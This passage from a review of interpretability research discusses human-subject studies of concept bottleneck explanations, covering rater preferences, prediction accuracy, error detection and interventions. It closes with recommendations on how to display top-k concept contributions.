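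The study compared the label-free ImageNet model with three others: an ordinary network, the same network with a sparse head, and the label-free model with a dense head. Each comparison used 350 images with three raters per image, for 3,150 ratings in total. The ordinary networks have no named concepts, so the study used an automatic method to name the units that contributed most.

| Label-free model compared with | Preferred the label-free model | After filtering |
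|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network, dense head | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary network, sparse head | 65.2% | 78.8% |

The filtered figures leave out every worker who gave an inconsistent answer, such as calling two explanations equally reasonable and then saying that the more reasonable one was more informative. Filtering removes some careless workers, but it may also remove many ties, which alone would raise the percentages, so the unfiltered figures are safer to quote.

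Sparsity made little difference to the ratings, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that dense and sparse heads often have similar top-five concepts, although the five account for only a few per cent of a dense head's decision and often 60 to 70 per cent of a sparse head's. A list of names doesn't show raters this difference, which is the main advantage of a sparse head, so the result isn't evidence that sparsity is useless.

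Raters gave relevance to the image as a reason for their preference in about 80 per cent of cases, and informativeness in only about 30 per cent. Five accurate phrases about a photograph would probably do well on this test even if the model had used none of them. The concept names may also explain part of the preference, since raters in the separate naming study thought the label-free model's names fitted slightly better than the ordinary network's.

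Srivastava and colleagues used the same approach to compare VLG-CBM with two other models, with 200 images per comparison and three annotators per image. They converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is a tie and higher scores favour VLG-CBM. It scored 3.33 against the label-free model and 3.38 against LM4CV, both with a standard deviation of 1.54.

With 600 ratings per comparison, the standard error is about 1.54 / √600 = 0.06, so a lead of 0.33 is unlikely to be chance. Ratings of the same image aren't independent, but even if we count each image only once, the standard error is about 0.11, a third of the lead. But the preference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation of 1.54 is also larger than the 1.41 we would see if annotators had chosen all five answers equally often, so many of them must have had strong preferences, some for one list and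 some for the other.

These scores support the claim that people on average find VLG-CBM's lists somewhat more reasonable, but they don't show that the lists are more faithful to the model. The "bird pizza" experiment described earlier illustrates the difference. Replacing VLG-CBM's concept names with nonsense hardly affected its accuracy, but it would surely have ruined the lists' ratings.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

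*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 125 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw a photograph of a scene and marked which of a set of concepts were present. The interface used their answers to update the scores of four classes, where each score was a weighted sum of concepts, and participants then guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

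| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct prediction of the model's output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the class that scores highest when scores are calculated from the participant's answers. The researchers used only images for which correct concept labels would lead to the model's answer, so perfect recognition would have scored 100 per cent. Participants scored more than a third below that because they misjudged which concepts were present. The advantage over example images is too small to rely on, since individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points and each group had only about 31 people, assuming equal groups.

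Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32 concepts, based mostly on participants' stated preferences. When participants weighed simplicity against correctness, 82 per cent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent chose 64. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, though participants got worse at recognising concepts and took longer. The test is also harder than reading a contribution chart, which already shows the model's judgement of every concept. For a chart, 32 is better understood as the most concepts people are willing to read than the most they can understand.

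The interface in that study did the arithmetic, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) left more of it to the participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

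People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. This supports short explanations, but the participants saw weights, which they could apply to the next apartment. A contribution chart shows only the products of weights and activations, so it gives little help in predicting the model's answer for another bird.

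Later work has measured how well people predict a model's output separately from what they think of the explanation. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. They also rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was. This design can detect explanations that people rate highly but can't use to predict the output.

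Human studies are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people. The language models receive concept explanations and try to predict a classifier's output. *ConSim* presents this as an approximation that can justify human studies, not as a substitute for them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicated and extended the method, warns that the language models can bypass the explanations. A language model could classify the text itself and assume that the classifier agrees. A high score would then be weak evidence of what a person could learn from the explanation.

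### Do people notice the model's mistakes?

In an experiment on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 per bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

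The weights showed enough to find the problem, since three bathrooms added $1.05 million. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms essentially removed the effect.

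Seeing the weights didn't make people follow good predictions more closely either. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden weights, but their price estimates were no closer to the two-feature model's predictions.

Showing people concepts may help them more than showing them weights. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested models with six concepts and a linear head in two studies with 705 people in total. In one study, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. One group had no help, a second saw the model's answer, a third also saw which of the six concepts, such as "time pressure", the model had detected, and a fourth could change the concepts as well. The display didn't include weights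 or contributions.

Accuracy was 76 per cent without help, 81 per cent with the model's answer, and 83 per cent in both groups that saw concepts. The three groups with help didn't differ significantly overall. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts without being able to change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because each person saw only two such emails, from a pool of six, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

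The two sets of results may be compatible. Someone reading an email can check whether it puts them under time pressure, so a list of detected concepts can expose a wrong concept score. The apartment's features were all correct, but the model combined them wrongly, and showing people the weights didn't help them see that. A top-k list may therefore be better for finding mistakes in the scores than mistakes in the head, at least for non-specialists.

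The label-free and VLG-CBM crowd studies provide little evidence about what people learn from a top-k list. Raters in both studies judged which explanation was better, not whether the model was right. In the label-free study, Oikarinen and colleagues also showed raters only correct predictions.

### Do people know what would change a decision?

One way to find out what people learn from a top-k list is to let them change the concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let participants move a slider for a concept and watch the prediction update. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 lay people played blackjack. The models had a nonlinear final stage instead of a linear head.

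Most changes left the prediction the same. The dermatology participants made 93 changes, of which 14 changed the prediction, and the blackjack players made 243, of which 29 did. Furby and colleagues conclude that people needed several interactions, which a static list doesn't offer, to understand how the model made its decisions.

Many people didn't use the sliders. Of the 52 blackjack players who had them, 23 made changes, as did 7 of the 12 dermatology participants. Explanations increased agreement with the model but didn't significantly improve participants' accuracy. Furby and colleagues found that trust was sometimes misplaced. The skin model was right on only 70 per cent of the images in the study, so agreeing with it more often wasn't always an improvement.

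Bogani and colleagues are more positive about interaction. In their email study, people mainly changed concepts that the model had detected incorrectly, as the designers of these models intend. From this study and another on telling two sparrow species apart, they conclude that concept models can improve accuracy when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. The last condition is hard to interpret because people who choose to use the controls may also be more careful.

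### What should the list show?

None of these experiments compared the same concept list with and without magnitudes, a remainder or a second class. The case for including them comes partly from the experiments and partly from the arithmetic. All three fit in a small table:

| Concept | Woodpecker | Cardinal (runner-up) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red head | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Black-and-white wings | 0.72 | −0.40 |
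| NOT crest | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Sum of 2 other concepts | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| **Logit** | **3.42** | **1.41** |

The crowd study gives the best evidence for showing magnitudes and the remainder. Raters who saw only names couldn't tell an explanation that covered most of a decision from one that covered almost none of it. Five bars from a dense head can look as impressive as five from a sparse one, so the explanation has to show the remainder as well as the bars, drawn to the same scale.

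The main reason to include the runner-up column is the arithmetic of margins described earlier. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed people four classes side by side, and the 2025 text study showed them each concept's contribution to a comparison between classes, so people can at least use such displays. Neither study tested whether the comparison helped. When the two classes have different top concepts, it makes sense to choose the rows by their contribution to the margin.

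Adding numbers has a downside, as the apartment experiments showed. Showing five to eight concepts seems a sensible default, with the scores and weights behind each product hidden until the reader asks for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internals by default, and asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's prediction.

They also suggest warning people about unusual inputs. With standardised scores, a display could easily flag a single extreme score, such as the photograph's tree-trunk score of 6.0. An unusual combination of ordinary scores, which is closer to what went wrong with the three-bathroom apartment, would be harder to flag.
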